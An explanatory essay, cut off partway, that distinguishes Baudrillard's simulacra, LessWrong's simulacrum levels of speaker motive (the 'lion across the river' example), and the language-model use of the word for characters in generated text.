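# Three meanings of "simulacra": Baudrillard's signs, LessWrong's simulacrum levels and the characters of language models

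## One word with three uses

A simulacrum (plural: simulacra) is, in ordinary English, an image or imitation of a person or thing. Three sets of writers have given the word more particular jobs. The French theorist Jean Baudrillard used it for signs that no longer answer to any reality. Contributors to the internet forum LessWrong speak of "simulacrum levels", a scale of the motives people have for saying what they say. And since 2022, people who write about language models, the programs behind chatbots, have used it for the characters and other things that turn up in the text these programs produce. All three uses occur in writing about artificial intelligence, and they mean quite different things:

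- The old town in the theme park is a simulacrum.
- Her praise for the budget was at simulacrum level 3.
- The sea captain in the chatbot's story is a simulacrum.

Calling the old town a simulacrum in Baudrillard's sense means that it reproduces no town that ever stood, yet helps determine what visitors think a real old town is. It would therefore be odd to call it a bad copy. The remark about the budget concerns the speaker's reason for praising it. She wanted to show that she belongs with its supporters, whatever she thinks of the figures, and her praise may even be accurate. Calling the captain a simulacrum means only that he is a character in generated text and is distinct from the program. It doesn't imply that he is fake or inferior, or that no real captain resembles him.

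### The word before Baudrillard

Merriam-Webster's *simulacrum* derives the word from the Latin *simulare*, "to pretend" or "imitate", with a suffix that Latin used for instruments. The Latin noun could mean a likeness, a statue, a figure in a dream, a phantom or a sham appearance. A Latin dictionary entry that a blogger copied out as *sĭmŭlācrum* (2012) cites Caesar and Cicero using *simulacra* for statues of the gods, Ovid for the reflection that Narcissus tries to catch in the water, and Livy for a mock sea battle. Cicero also dismissed certain rites as *simulacra* of auspices (the reading of omens from birds) and "auspicia nullo modo", in no way auspices. Latin writers thus used the word both respectfully and to suggest an empty copy, a sense that some accounts of the English word place in the nineteenth century.

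English and Scots adopted the word mainly for images, often of pagan gods. The Dictionary of the Scots Language's *Simulacre* (2001) defines the older form as an image of a god as an object of worship, with quotations beginning before 1400. In one from about 1420, a speaker complains that a "similakare" called Jupiter cannot speak, look or hear. Merriam-Webster's *simulacre* also dates that form to the fourteenth century. Merriam-Webster dates *simulacrum* itself to the fifteenth century, while Dictionary.com's entry *simulacrum* gives 1590–1600. By the late nineteenth century, the English word commonly suggested something that looks like the original but lacks its substance.

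That ordinary sense is still in use and also appears in writing about AI. Merriam-Webster's recent examples include a November 2025 news article on the philosopher Gwen Nally, who argues that chatbots deliver "only the simulacrum of affection". She means that the affection looks real but isn't, which readers can understand without knowing any of the three special uses.

Philosophers' interest in misleading copies is older than the Latin word. In Plato's *Sophist*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC, a visitor from the Greek city of Elea tries to define the sophist, a paid teacher of argument. He suspects that sophists make images out of words, so he first asks what kinds of image there are. One art, likeness-making, copies the original's proportions in length, breadth and depth and gives each part its proper colour. Theaetetus, the young man he is questioning, asks whether imitators don't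 always try to do this.

The visitor replies that it does not when the work is very large. The top of a colossal statue is farther from a viewer on the ground than the bottom is, so the head would look too small if the sculptor kept the true proportions. Sculptors therefore enlarge the upper parts to make the figure look right from the ground. If a viewer could see such a large work from a proper vantage point, it would not even resemble what it is meant to resemble. In Harold North Fowler's translation, Plato's *Sophist* (1921), the visitor calls such an image an "appearance" and the art that makes it "fantastic art".

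The philosopher Fiona Leigh (2009), in *Plato on Art, Perspective, and Beauty in the Sophist*, illustrates the point with Michelangelo's *David*, whose head is too large for its body because the sculptor meant people to see it from across a square. She also points out that the statue's false proportions give a viewer in the square a fair idea of how David looked, so an image made to look right from one position need not deceive anyone about its subject. The sophist's images also depend on a viewpoint, but that viewpoint is the audience's ignorance, which the sophist uses to give them a false idea. Images on both sides of Plato's division have an original, and the division concerns how well they preserve it.

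Plato's Greek word for the second sort of image was *phantasma*. According to Kingston University's page *Simulacrum*, the Renaissance scholar Marsilio Ficino translated it as the Latin *simulacrum* in his commentary on the dialogue, and Auguste Diès used *le simulacre* in his French translation of 1923. Daniel W. Smith (2006), in *The concept of the simulacrum*, names Pierre Klossowski, Gilles Deleuze and Baudrillard as the French thinkers who chiefly developed the notion, and says their versions "must be carefully distinguished from each other". Klossowski took the term from church fathers who objected to how Roman theatre portrayed the gods. Deleuze wanted to overturn Plato's ranking and defend the images Plato had placed at the bottom.

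People outside philosophy departments tend to mix up the ordinary sense of "simulacrum" with Baudrillard's. *Terms of Art #40*, a short glossary entry on the blog Aesthetics for Birds, separates the two fairly well. It says a simulacrum may be any slightly "off" representation, such as a wax sculpture of Brad Pitt, or a copy without an original, such as a shop mannequin modelled on nobody in particular, which is what the blogger takes Baudrillard to mean. Even so, a reader replied that Baudrillard "suffers because of oversimplifications like this".

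### Signs, forum posts and generated text

Baudrillard's sense of the word depends on terms from the study of signs. A sign is anything that stands for something else, such as a word, a photograph or a wedding ring. Its referent is the thing in the world that it stands for. The referent of "the Eiffel Tower" is an iron structure in Paris. Ferdinand de Saussure, the Swiss linguist whose *Course in General Linguistics* appeared in 1916, divided the sign into a signifier, the sound or visible form, and a signified, the concept that goes with it. The signified is easy to mistake for the referent, but a sign can work with a signified and no referent. "Unicorn" has a form and a concept, and people use the word without trouble, although there are no unicorns for it to refer to.

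LessWrong is a public discussion site. According to its user guide, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, founded it in 2009 for people who had liked his earlier blog posts. Its FAQ describes it as a community dedicated to improving reasoning and decision-making. Members publish blog-like posts, often under a pseudonym, without journal-style peer review beforehand. Other members comment and vote posts and comments up or down, and the votes add up to a score called karma.

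Posts later go through something closer to peer review. Each winter, members look back at posts that are at least a year old and ask which of them "withstood further and extended scrutiny", in the words of the LessWrong announcement for 2022. LessWrong's usual format begins with two weeks of preliminary voting, in which a post needs two votes to go forward. During the next four weeks, members discuss the posts, and each post needs at least one written review to stay in the running. The last two weeks are for a final vote under a quadratic system, in which each additional vote for the same post uses up more of a member's voting allowance than the one before. Anyone may write a review, but in the 2023 round LessWrong restricted voting to people whose accounts predated that year.

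The site also has wiki pages, which members edit jointly. A typical page defines a term and lists the posts that discuss it.

These formats are not equally good evidence of what a term means. A post shows how its author used the term, and a comment shows how one reader understood it. A review adds hindsight but is still one member's opinion. Newcomers often read a wiki page first, but wiki pages compress several posts into a few lines and can lose distinctions made in the posts.

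Understanding the third use requires a rough idea of what a language model does. The model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The captain unrolled the", for example, it might give "map" a probability of 0.4, "chart" 0.3 and "sail" 0.1, with thousands of other tokens sharing the rest. (The figures are invented.) Software then picks one token according to these probabilities, a step known as sampling. It will choose "map" more often than "chart", but it may well choose "chart". It appends the token to the text, the model computes new probabilities for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the passage ends.

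In symbols, if x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of a passage, the probability that the model gives to the whole passage is

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

where the bar means "given". Each factor is one step of the cycle. An early choice alters every later factor, so two runs from the same beginning can drift into different stories, in one of which the captain drowns.

That beginning is called the prompt, and the model continues from it. It can be half a sentence or a long document. In a chatbot, it usually includes instructions that the user never sees, the conversation so far and the user's latest message. A captain is likely to appear if the prompt is the opening of a sea story, but very unlikely if it is the opening of a tax form. The same model continues both, which is one reason writers on the subject wanted separate words for the model and the characters in its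 text.

### Several senses, borrowing and conflation

Many words have more than one sense without causing confusion. When a crane lifts a steel beam, readers can tell that the word means the machine and not the bird. Sometimes a writer deliberately borrows a term because part of its meaning is useful in a new context. Computer scientists borrowed "virus" from biology because the programs they had in mind copy themselves by means of a host, but they left out other parts of the meaning, such as proteins and fever. A borrowed term can differ greatly from its source without anyone having made a mistake.

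Conflation is a mistake in reasoning. It consists in drawing a conclusion that holds for one sense of a word from a statement made in another sense. Here is a small case:

> The captain in the chatbot's story is a simulacrum. A simulacrum has no original. So the captain has no original.

This argument is invalid because its two premises use "simulacrum" in different senses. The first uses the language-model sense and means that the captain is a character in generated text. The general claim about originals uses Baudrillard's sense and means that a sign that has lost its tie to any original has no original. It doesn't follow from these premises that the captain has no original. For example, if a user asks a chatbot to write a speech for Abraham Lincoln, the Lincoln who speaks is a simulacrum in the language-model sense, but he has an original.

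The conclusion about the captain might still be true. A critic could argue that Baudrillard's description fits the captain because he derives from films that were themselves copying other films. The critic would then be applying Baudrillard's theory, not confusing two senses of the word, and the strength of the argument would depend on the evidence about the films. To tell whether someone has confused two senses, we therefore have to check the steps of their argument, since a mention of Baudrillard in an essay on chatbots is little evidence by itself.

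Borrowing also needs evidence. An author's own acknowledgement is the best evidence, but a distinctive phrase or a scheme with matching parts can also help. Dates only show whether borrowing was possible. Baudrillard's book *Simulacres et simulation* came out in 1981. LessWrong writers worked out their levels mainly in 2019 and 2020, and the language-model use followed in 2022, when a pseudonymous author called janus published the essay "Simulators". Baudrillard died in 2007, two years before LessWrong existed, so he could not have borrowed from it. The later writers could have taken the word from him, directly or through other writers. They could also have found it in a dictionary, defined as "image, representation", when they needed a noun to go with "simulate".

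## Baudrillard: signs that no longer refer to a reality

Baudrillard's early books dealt largely with consumer goods. Marx had distinguished a commodity's use-value, what it is good for, from its exchange value, what it fetches on the market. Baudrillard added sign-value, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Baudrillard* describes as the expression of style, prestige, luxury and power. Someone who spends ten thousand euros on a watch is paying mostly for sign-value rather than for a way to tell the time. Baudrillard then asked what happens to a society when such signs multiply until people deal mainly with them.

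His best-known answer is "The Precession of Simulacra", the opening essay of *Simulacra and Simulation* (1981). "Precession" here means that the simulacrum comes before the reality. LessWrong writers later reworked a list from this essay into their simulacrum levels, and janus quotes from the essay in "Simulators". The quotations below follow Sheila Faria Glaser's translation, published by the University of Michigan Press. An older English version, which Mark Poster included in a volume of selected writings as *Simulacra and Simulations* (1988), has different wording in several important places.

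Both versions begin with an epigraph that ends "The simulacrum is true." It is credited to Ecclesiastes, though no such verse exists there. According to the epigraph, talk of a truth behind the image hides the fact that there isn't one, which reverses the usual idea that an image may hide a truth. If nothing lies behind the simulacrum, nobody can unmask it as false, and in that sense it is true. Baudrillard prints the attribution without comment, so we can't tell from the essay whether he meant it as a joke, a trap or a demonstration. It works as a demonstration either way, because the name of a biblical book makes the sentence look like an ancient quotation, though no original exists.

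### The map and the patient

The essay starts from a short story by the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges, who presented it as an extract from an invented travel book of 1658. The cartographers of an empire draw a map so detailed that it covers the territory exactly. The empire declines, the map frays, and only a few shreds survive in the deserts. In the story, the land exists before the map and outlasts it. Baudrillard reverses this. He says that today the map comes before the territory and produces it, and that the shreds rotting in the desert are shreds of the real.

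Many retellings stop there, but Baudrillard adds at once that "even inverted, Borges's fable is unusable". We can only swap a map and a territory if we can still tell them apart, and he thinks that difference has disappeared. An ordinary map can be wrong because we can check it against the land. He has in mind something closer to a template, from which people can produce reality any number of times.

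Opinion polls are a good illustration, and Baudrillard had already discussed them at length in *Symbolic Exchange and Death* (1976). A pollster chooses a question and the permitted answers. People pick one, newspapers print the totals as "public opinion", politicians and voters take positions on those totals, and the next poll measures those positions. On his account, no finished public opinion existed beforehand for the pollster to measure well or badly. He nevertheless calls the result "not an unreal but a hyperreal political substance", because it exists and people respond to it.

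In the 1981 essay, Baudrillard argues that simulation removes the difference between a thing and its imitation, using a distinction from the lexicographer Émile Littré. A man who pretends to be ill goes to bed and makes everyone believe that he is ill, while a man who simulates an illness "produces in himself some of the symptoms". Pretending keeps the difference between sick and well intact, so a doctor can expose the pretender by finding a normal temperature. The simulator does have a fever, and Baudrillard concludes that one cannot objectively treat him as ill or as not ill.

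Armies traditionally unmasked and punished malingerers, but Baudrillard says an army may now discharge a very good simulator as if he were a genuine heart patient or madman. Military psychologists reason that anyone this good at acting crazy must be crazy, and Baudrillard thinks they have a point.

The argument is weaker for some illnesses than for others. A person can bring on a racing heart and weight loss by swallowing thyroid hormone, and a blood test can show that the hormone came from outside the body. The symptoms are real, but their cause still distinguishes this patient from someone with a diseased thyroid. The difficulty is more serious where doctors have only behaviour to go by, as they largely did with madness. Baudrillard quotes a psychiatrist's reply from 1865 that each form of madness has its own succession of symptoms, which the simulator won't know. He dismisses this as an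 effort to save the principle of truth at all costs. That may describe the psychiatrist's motive, but it doesn't show that he was wrong about the symptoms.

### Four phases of the image

Baudrillard moves from medicine to religious images and the iconoclasts, the Christians who destroyed icons. On his reading, they feared that the icons concealed nothing, and that God had only ever existed as his own simulacrum. The usual explanation is that they thought pictures gave people a false idea of God, but he replies that this would have been no reason to smash the icons, since "one can live with the idea of distorted truth". He is speculating about their motives and offers no testimony from them. The example distinguishes the worry that an image misrepresents something from the worry that there is nothing for it to represent.

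He then lists four phases of the image. A hypothetical dairy that prints a picture of a farm on its milk cartons can go through all four.

1. The image "is the reflection of a profound reality". The carton carries a photograph of Hill Farm, where the milk comes from, and a shopper who drove out there would recognise the place. Baudrillard calls this a good appearance and compares it to a sacrament.
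2. The image "masks and denatures a profound reality". The dairy retouches the photograph. The concrete sheds vanish, and cows that spend their lives indoors now stand on grass. A reporter could expose this by going to the farm with a camera. In Baudrillard's religious vocabulary, the image has become an evil appearance.
3. The image "masks the absence of a profound reality". The dairy has grown and mixes milk from four hundred suppliers, and Hill Farm has closed. Its name and picture stay on the carton, and they stop shoppers from noticing that there is no such farm. Baudrillard says that such an image "plays at being an appearance" and belongs to sorcery.
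4. The image "has no relation to any reality whatsoever" and is "its own pure simulacrum". Nobody takes the red barn for a particular farm any more. The designer copied it from other cartons, and it means "milk" because other cartons have it too. Baudrillard now drops the word "appearance" and speaks of simulation.

Suppose that a farmer who wants visitors then paints his grey barn red because they expect a farm to look that way. The picture came first, and the farmer changed his barn to match it. "Precession" adds this step, which the definition of the fourth phase does not require.

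Baudrillard puts the decisive change between the second phase and the third. When the retouched photograph is exposed, the public learns the truth about Hill Farm. Shoppers who find out about the closed farm learn that they were deceived, but there is no working farm for them to learn the truth about. He therefore places ideology, in the sense of a false picture that hides how things really are, before this change.

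The fourth phase is hard to take literally. The barn on the carton derives, through many earlier drawings, from real barns, so it has some relation to reality. The description is more plausible as a claim that the sign now gets its meaning from the other signs around it.

The wording also depends on the translator. Glaser has "profound reality" and "denatures", while the version in Baudrillard's *Simulacra and Simulations* has "basic reality" and "perverts". Glaser is closer to the French, which is *réalité profonde* and *dénature*. "Basic" suggests a bottom layer of plain fact, while "profound" suggests something deep behind the image, which suits a passage about God better than an example like milk. Some online copies of Glaser's text also split the fourth phase over two lines, so the list seems to have five phases, but the commentary after it covers four.

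### Three orders of simulacra

Baudrillard also has a second list, which addresses a different question. It distinguishes three orders of simulacra, each of which dominated a period of history and went with what he calls a law of value. The list is in a chapter of his 1976 book. A note in the 1981 essay refers readers to that chapter when he says that Borges's map now has only the charm of "second-order simulacra".

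| Order | Period | Law of value | Examples he uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit | Renaissance to Industrial Revolution | Natural | Stucco, the clockwork automaton |
| Production | Industrial era | Market | Goods made in series, the robot |
| Simulation | The present | Structural | The genetic code, opinion polls |

In Baudrillard's account, rank determined who could display which signs before the Renaissance, and imitating the signs of a higher rank was an offence. He warns against nostalgia for this order, because a brutal hierarchy kept the signs clear. Once the hierarchy loosened, people could imitate signs of prestige, and the stage he calls the counterfeit began. Stucco is his favourite example because one cheap material could imitate velvet curtains, wooden cornices or the flesh of an angel. A counterfeit still depends on being different from the real thing. He describes an automaton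 so lifelike that the illusionist who showed it on stage made his own movements jerky so that the audience could tell them apart.

A robot's job is to work, so the question of whether it could pass for a man doesn't arise. Similarly, if a factory mass-produces ten thousand spoons, it makes no sense to ask which is the original and which are imitations, because the spoons are interchangeable.

In the order of simulation, makers start from a model and design things from the outset to be reproduced and varied. A modern car range is an example, though not one of Baudrillard's. Engineers develop one platform, then derive dozens of versions from it through small, planned differences. The "structural" law of value means that a thing's value comes from its place among the other terms of a code, much as a red traffic light gets its meaning by contrast with green. In their introduction to the 2017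 edition of Baudrillard's *Symbolic Exchange and Death*, the sociologists Mike Gane and Nicholas Gane trace the same sequence in ideas of economic value. Value came first from nature, then from production, and finally from the play of monetary signs, with no gold standard to tie a currency to anything else.

The phases of the image classify relations between an image and reality, while the orders classify historical periods by the kind of simulacrum that dominates them. Readers can easily equate the two lists because Baudrillard calls the phases "successive", says that the turn from the second to the third opens an era, and uses "simulation" for the last item on both lists. But all four phases can occur in the same place at the same time. A passport photograph taken today, for example, reflects a face, although Baudrillard would say that it comes from the period of simulation.

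The items don't match up either. The historical list has no order of faithful images because it begins with the counterfeit. The spoons of the second order neither distort a reality, like a second-phase image, nor hide the absence of one, like a third-phase image. If a summary doesn't name the list, "third stage" could mean a picture of a farm that has closed or the whole of the present age.

### Disneyland and the hyperreal

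Both sets of numbers apply to the most famous example in the 1981 essay, Disneyland. The park offers pirates, a frontier and a future world, all openly make-believe, but Baudrillard says that visitors come mainly for a miniature America, with its values and its cheerful crowds, which contrasts with the loneliness of the car park outside. The critic Louis Marin had already read the park as an idealised picture of American life that covers up the country's contradictions. If that were all, Disneyland would be an image in the second phase, a distorted picture of something real.

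Baudrillard accepts Marin's reading ("Certainly") but says that it hides something else. Because Disneyland is openly imaginary, visitors suppose that the world beyond the car park is real. In his view, Los Angeles and the America around it are already products of models and images, so the park protects the belief that there is a real America to return to. He likewise argues that adults go to Disneyland to act like children, which lets them believe that they are grown up the rest of the time.

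Disneyland therefore conceals an absence, as an image in the third phase does. Baudrillard says it covers a simulation "of the third order", meaning the present historical order. The third phase and the third order share a number only by coincidence. He also calls Disneyland a perfect model of all the orders entangled together.

An ordinary shopping street may well seem authentic next to a plastic castle, but that doesn't show that the street is unreal. Baudrillard assumes that it is, and the contrast with Disneyland would explain only why people might fail to notice. He also says that the park exists "in order to" hide the condition of America, without saying whose purpose this is. He gets some of the supporting detail wrong too, reporting that Walt Disney lies frozen, awaiting resurrection, when Disney's family had him cremated.

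Calling Los Angeles hyperreal is different from calling it fake. A fake has a genuine counterpart, and finding that counterpart usually settles whether something is fake. Baudrillard defines the hyperreal as "the generation by models of a real without origin or reality", so a hyperreal thing has no original to compare it with. It can still be physically solid, and nobody needs to be lying about it.

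Baudrillard's example of the Loud family shows this more clearly than his example of Disneyland. In 1971, a television crew spent seven months filming the family's daily life without a script. The parents separated during the filming, and viewers argued over whether television had caused it. The producer boasted that the Louds had lived as if the crew were not there. Baudrillard finds this claim neither true nor false, because the audience was watching a family life that included a camera crew. He also calls the family "already hyperreal" before filming, since the producers had chosen it to fit a statistical ideal, with a California home, three garages and five children. The Louds were not actors and their divorce was real, but the model of a typical family came first, and the programme then presented the Louds to millions of people as what a family is.

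(He says that television broadcast three hundred hours of this nonstop. That was roughly the amount of film shot, which the producers cut to twelve episodes.)

### "A copy without an original"

This is the usual short definition of Baudrillard's simulacrum, and it is somewhat useful as a first approximation. It fits the third phase, in which the farm pictured on the carton no longer exists. But it is both too broad and too narrow.

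Some of Baudrillard's simulacra have originals. He counts a stucco curtain that imitates a velvet one as a first-order simulacrum. In the 1981 essay, he describes the painted cave at Lascaux in France, which the authorities had closed to the public to preserve it. Visitors looked at the authentic cave through a peephole and then toured an exact replica five hundred metres away. Baudrillard says the duplication is enough to make both the cave and the replica artificial.

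He goes further with the cloister of Saint-Michel de Cuxa, parts of which had ended up in a New York museum. He argues that returning the stones to their first site would be more artificial than leaving them in New York, where at least no one mistook the setting for the original one. He calls the restored cloister "a total simulacrum", even though it would consist of the original stones in their original place and so would not be a copy without an original.

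On the other hand, many things lack an original without posing the problem Baudrillard sees in the present. None of the ten thousand spoons is the original, but they belong to the industrial order, which he thinks we are leaving behind. A drawing of a unicorn has no original either, but it doesn't weaken anyone's sense of what is real.

The gloss leaves out how simulacra affect what people count as real. Baudrillard's polls, museums and television families help set the standard by which people judge what a real opinion, cave or family is. That is also why he can apply the word to the Lascaux replica, which changes what it means to visit the original cave, now something visitors see through a peephole.

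### Does he overstate the loss of reality?

According to the Ganes, critics of Baudrillard's *Symbolic Exchange and Death* saw it as a frivolous attempt to drop social problems and inequality in favour of the "hyperreal". The objection is that if the real has gone, then poverty and war have gone too, or at least there is no longer any reason to study them.

A related complaint is that no evidence could count against him. In the 1981 essay, Baudrillard asks whether a given bombing in Italy is the work of the far left, the far right, centrists who want to discredit both, or the police. He answers that "all of this is simultaneously true" and that looking for proof doesn't end the uncertainty. But somebody planted the bomb, and investigators sometimes find out who. When he does make factual claims, he can be careless. He says that defeat in Vietnam had no internal repercussions in America, although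 the war helped end conscription and led Congress to pass a law limiting the president's power to wage war.

Baudrillard's defenders can answer the charge of frivolity quite well. He writes that the Vietnam War was no less atrocious for being a simulacrum, because "the flesh suffers just the same". He denies that the two sides were truly enemies with opposed aims. That may be a bad claim about the meaning of the conflict, but he does not deny that people died.

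The Ganes add that many critics seem to have read little of Baudrillard's *Symbolic Exchange and Death* beyond its chapter on simulacra. That chapter belongs to a longer argument about money, labour and power. In that argument, according to the Ganes, what counts as real emerges only with simulacra and changes from one order to the next. On this reading, Baudrillard is describing the breakdown of one way of deciding what is real, by checking signs against something outside them, and is not denying that Los Angeles physically exists.

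This seems to me the best reading of him, and it answers the cruder attacks, but it does much less to answer the complaint about evidence. Researchers can study whether polls change votes, or whether a replica changes what visitors value in a cave. Baudrillard rejects this kind of test. He says the problem with polls "is not their objective influence at all", which he thinks people's resistance and inertia largely cancel, but the spread of simulation through social life as a whole. It is difficult to say what would show a claim that broad to be wrong. His observations about particular institutions can be sharp and possible to check, but they don't support the claim that the same thing has happened everywhere, and they are interesting without it. He later told the interviewer Sylvère Lotringer that he didn't believe the scheme of three orders held up.

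### Can one speaker have a simulacrum?

In Baudrillard's usage, a simulacrum is a sign, an image or a model that functions in a social order. He insists that simulacra are more than a play of signs, because they involve "social relations and a social power". The opposite of simulation is representation, not truthfulness. Representation treats a sign as equivalent to something real that could guarantee it. A liar knows or believes that things are otherwise and relies on his listeners' trust in the difference between true and false. Lying therefore leaves the principle of reality intact, as does pretending to be ill.

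For Baudrillard, the meaning of a political remark depends little on the speaker's intention. Enrico Berlinguer, the leader of the Italian Communist Party, had said that nobody should be afraid of the Communists taking power in Italy. According to Baudrillard, this could mean that the Communists would change nothing fundamental about capitalism, that they don't want power and will never take it, or that real power no longer exists, so it doesn't matter who takes it. It could also mean that Berlinguer himself isn't afraid of a Communist government, or that he is. Baudrillard says that all these readings are true at once, and that the same logic is present in every party's discourse, though nobody wants it to be.

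One person can simulate, as the patient with the fever does, but he can't decide by himself what the simulation will count as. Baudrillard imagines staging a fake bank robbery with harmless weapons and a trusted hostage. The plan fails because everyone else responds to the signs of a robbery. A policeman really shoots, a customer has a heart attack, and somebody pays the ransom. If the hoax is discovered, a court may punish the organisers for wasting police time, but it has no category for simulation itself.

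A person can also become a simulacrum. Baudrillard says that each head of state has long been "nothing but the simulacrum of himself", and that people give their allegiance to this double and would give none to the actual man. Such a double requires a public, an office and a stock of images. A motive alone is not enough, so Baudrillard would not call an employee's private flattery of her boss a simulacrum.

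## LessWrong's simulacrum levels: four motives for saying something

On LessWrong, the flattering employee would be a good example. LessWrong's *Simulacrum Levels*, a wiki page, presents the levels as a framework for analysing the "different motivations people can have for making statements", so her level depends on why she praised her boss's plan. Roughly, at level 1, she thinks the plan is good. At level 2, she wants him to believe she thinks so, because he will treat her better. At level 3, she is showing the office that she is one of the boss's people. At level 4, she has worked out that it currently helps to be seen on his side.

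### Job titles and a Wikipedia summary

The scheme came out of private correspondence. In April 2019, the blogger Benjamin Hoffman, who posts on LessWrong as Benquo, published *Excerpts from a larger discussion about simulacra*. He and his friend Jessica Taylor had been discussing a third person's draft about how categories become political. One example was a world in which half the people with bad jobs have good titles.

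Taylor pointed out that titles would still be informative in such a world. An outside firm can't easily see who does what, so it will treat everyone with a good title alike and prefer them to people with bad titles. A title therefore predicts who can find another job and bargain with their present employer, even if it is a poor guide to the work they do. She added that people with bad jobs might welcome the confusion because it hides how bad their jobs are.

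The example reminded Taylor of *Simulacra and Simulation*, which she said she hadn't read. She pasted in Wikipedia's summary of Baudrillard's four phases, and she and Hoffman worked from that. The summary combines phrases from Glaser's translation with explanations by Wikipedia's editors. It calls the phases "stages", mentions what "we believe" about a sign, and says that signs at the third stage "claim to represent something real". Anyone who meets the phases in this form is already thinking about claims and whether people believe them, which leads easily to thinking about honesty and lying.

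Taylor took that step. On her reading, a group's words first get their meaning by matching reality. If the group does nothing to protect itself, lies outcompete the truth. The lies can still matter after people stop expecting them to be accurate, because social life involves what she calls "Schelling games", in which each player does best by choosing what the others will choose. Eventually, people treat statements only as game pieces, no longer even as lies. She called the four stages honesty, lies, "bullshit" and "pure power games".

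Hoffman replied by following job titles through four "worlds". In world 1, a company calls someone a manager because she manages people, and the title helps everyone keep track of who does what. As a side effect, other firms favour applicants who have held such a title, because an employer with money at stake chose them for the role and they have experience in it. Strangers also use the title to judge her social standing.

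In world 2, companies hand out managerial titles as a perk to people who want those side effects. The title is now less useful for tracking work, but it still brings benefits. For example, if an early employee of a start-up negotiates an impressive title and the company grows, the company will find it awkward not to make her a senior executive.

In World 3, an employee has the title "Vice President of Sorting". Interviewers have learned to ignore such titles, so they ask what the applicant actually did or phone around to find out. Hoffman says the title still impresses the employee's parents and lets the employee feel like a vice president rather than a labourer.

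By world 4, almost everyone senses that the titles refer to nothing, but nobody has anything real to contrast them with. A person who tells a good enough story about himself can get others to go along with it, even though they know his evidence is meaningless. Hoffman's examples are Donald Trump, who played a great businessman on television and then ran for president as one, and Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos. World 2 would suit Holmes better, because her investors lost their money by believing what she told them about her business, and a jury later convicted her of defrauding them.

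In this sequence, the word "manager" can lose its meaning without anyone intending it. Hoffman also expected the change to happen unevenly, as in a speculative bubble, with savvy people learning early which titles to avoid while others are still collecting them. Taylor agreed, and criticised her own first version for implying that everyone lives in the same world and knows which one it is. In practice, people who understand the game exploit the work of people who think they are still in world 1.

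### "There's a lion across the river"

Hoffman turned from companies' job titles to individual remarks in *Simulacra and Subjectivity*, a March 2020 post. In its example, one member of a wandering band reports where the food is. Another says there is a lion where he knows there is food, because he wants to keep the food for himself.

The standard version of the lion example comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's LessWrong posts, including *Simulacra Levels and their Interactions* (June 2020). Suppose a village is meeting to decide whether to cross a river, and a woman called Mara says, "There's a lion across the river."

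At level 1, Mara says this because she believes there is a lion and thinks the others should know. She would say the opposite if she believed the far bank was safe.

At level 2, Mara wants the villagers to stay at home and expects them to do so if they believe her. Perhaps she has found a fruit tree over there. If she wanted them to cross, she would say that there was no lion. She may have seen the lion, but she is at level 2 because she would have said the same thing if she hadn't. Zvi's *Simulacra Levels Summary* (2023) calls equating this level with lying "the key misunderstanding". Zvi thinks that most talk at this level is largely or entirely true, because true statements are so good at persuading people.

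At level 3, the popular villagers are too cool to cross the river, and they say things like "There's a lion." Mara says it to show that she is with them. She doesn't expect anyone to plan a route by it. She would say the opposite if her friends did, or if she made new friends who did.

The description of level 4 has changed. In the 2020 version, Mara is a politician who opposes "trans-river expansionism" because a focus group of undecided voters liked that position. She has no loyalty to the stay-at-home party and would say the opposite if the focus group had preferred it. By 2023, Zvi thought this made her sound too rational. He now holds that people who operate mainly at level 4 have mostly lost the ability to plan in this way, and go by mood and association. His new wording, for a warning about a pandemic, begins "It feels like the thing for me to say here". Such a speaker would change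 her statement when the mood in the room changed, and might not be able to explain why.

LessWrong's wiki page recommends asking what would make a speaker say the opposite, because speakers at every level may say the same true sentence. Suppose that hunters kill the lion, and Mara sees the carcass. At level 1, she tells the village that the lion is dead. At level 2, she keeps warning people about it until they hear the news. At level 3, she waits to find out what her friends are saying, and at level 4 she wants to know how voters are reacting to the news. We seldom get such a clear test in real life, so assigning a level to someone's remark usually means guessing their motive from what they have said on other occasions.

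Zvi holds that every statement has some effect on all four levels, and that the best communicators keep all of them in mind. He names characters for some of the levels and combinations. The Oracle, at level 1, speaks the truth whatever happens. The Sage, who combines levels 1 and 2, says only true things that won't have bad consequences. The Drone, at level 3, sings songs and carries signs for his side. The Politician ignores the facts and considers only levels 3 and 4. One reader of the 2020 post, who hadn't previously seen the point of the levels, wrote that these characters had helped the most.

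In Clearer Thinking's *Simulacra levels, moral mazes, and low-hanging fruit* (2023), a podcast interview, Zvi applied the levels to Anthony Fauci, the best-known public health official in the United States during the Covid pandemic. He thought different people heard Fauci at each of the four levels, and concluded that those who heard him at level 2 were right. On this view, Fauci said whatever he thought would get people vaccinated, because he thought vaccination was good for them. The host, Spencer Greenberg, had read Fauci the same way, and added that this enraged people who expected plain facts from a scientist.

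This accusation is milder than it sounds, since everything Fauci said about vaccines could be true and still be at level 2. It is also difficult to prove, because we would need to know what he would have said if the facts had been less encouraging.

### Phases beside levels

In August 2020, Zvi tried to show that Baudrillard's four phases and the four lion levels are the same, in *Unifying the Simulacra Definitions*. He was still working through Baudrillard's book and disliked most of what he had read, so he kept the list of phases and threw nearly everything else away. The two lists compare as follows:

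| | Baudrillard's phase: how does the image relate to reality? | Simulacrum level: why does the speaker say it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It reflects a reality | To tell people what is true |
| 2 | It distorts a reality | To get people to believe something and act on it |
| 3 | It hides the absence of a reality | To show which group she stands with |
| 4 | It has no relation to any reality | To gain from the way groups and ideas are associated, or because it feels like the thing to say |

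The left-hand list sorts images in a culture, such as the farm on the milk carton, by how they relate to reality, while the right-hand list sorts a speaker's remarks by what the speaker wants. Zvi says Baudrillard's definition deals with systems and processes, and the lion definition with actions and motivations, but he believes they go together. For example, a person who wants to inform others deals with reality directly, and a person who wants to manipulate them distorts it.

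He considers this "relatively uncontroversial" for the first two levels, but it fails even there, because motive and accuracy often go together but neither determines the other. If Mara has seen a lion and mentions it only to protect her fruit tree, her statement reflects reality, as in phase 1, although her motive puts her at level 2. A short-sighted neighbour who mistakes a log for a lion and rushes to warn everyone is at level 1, yet he gives the village a false picture.

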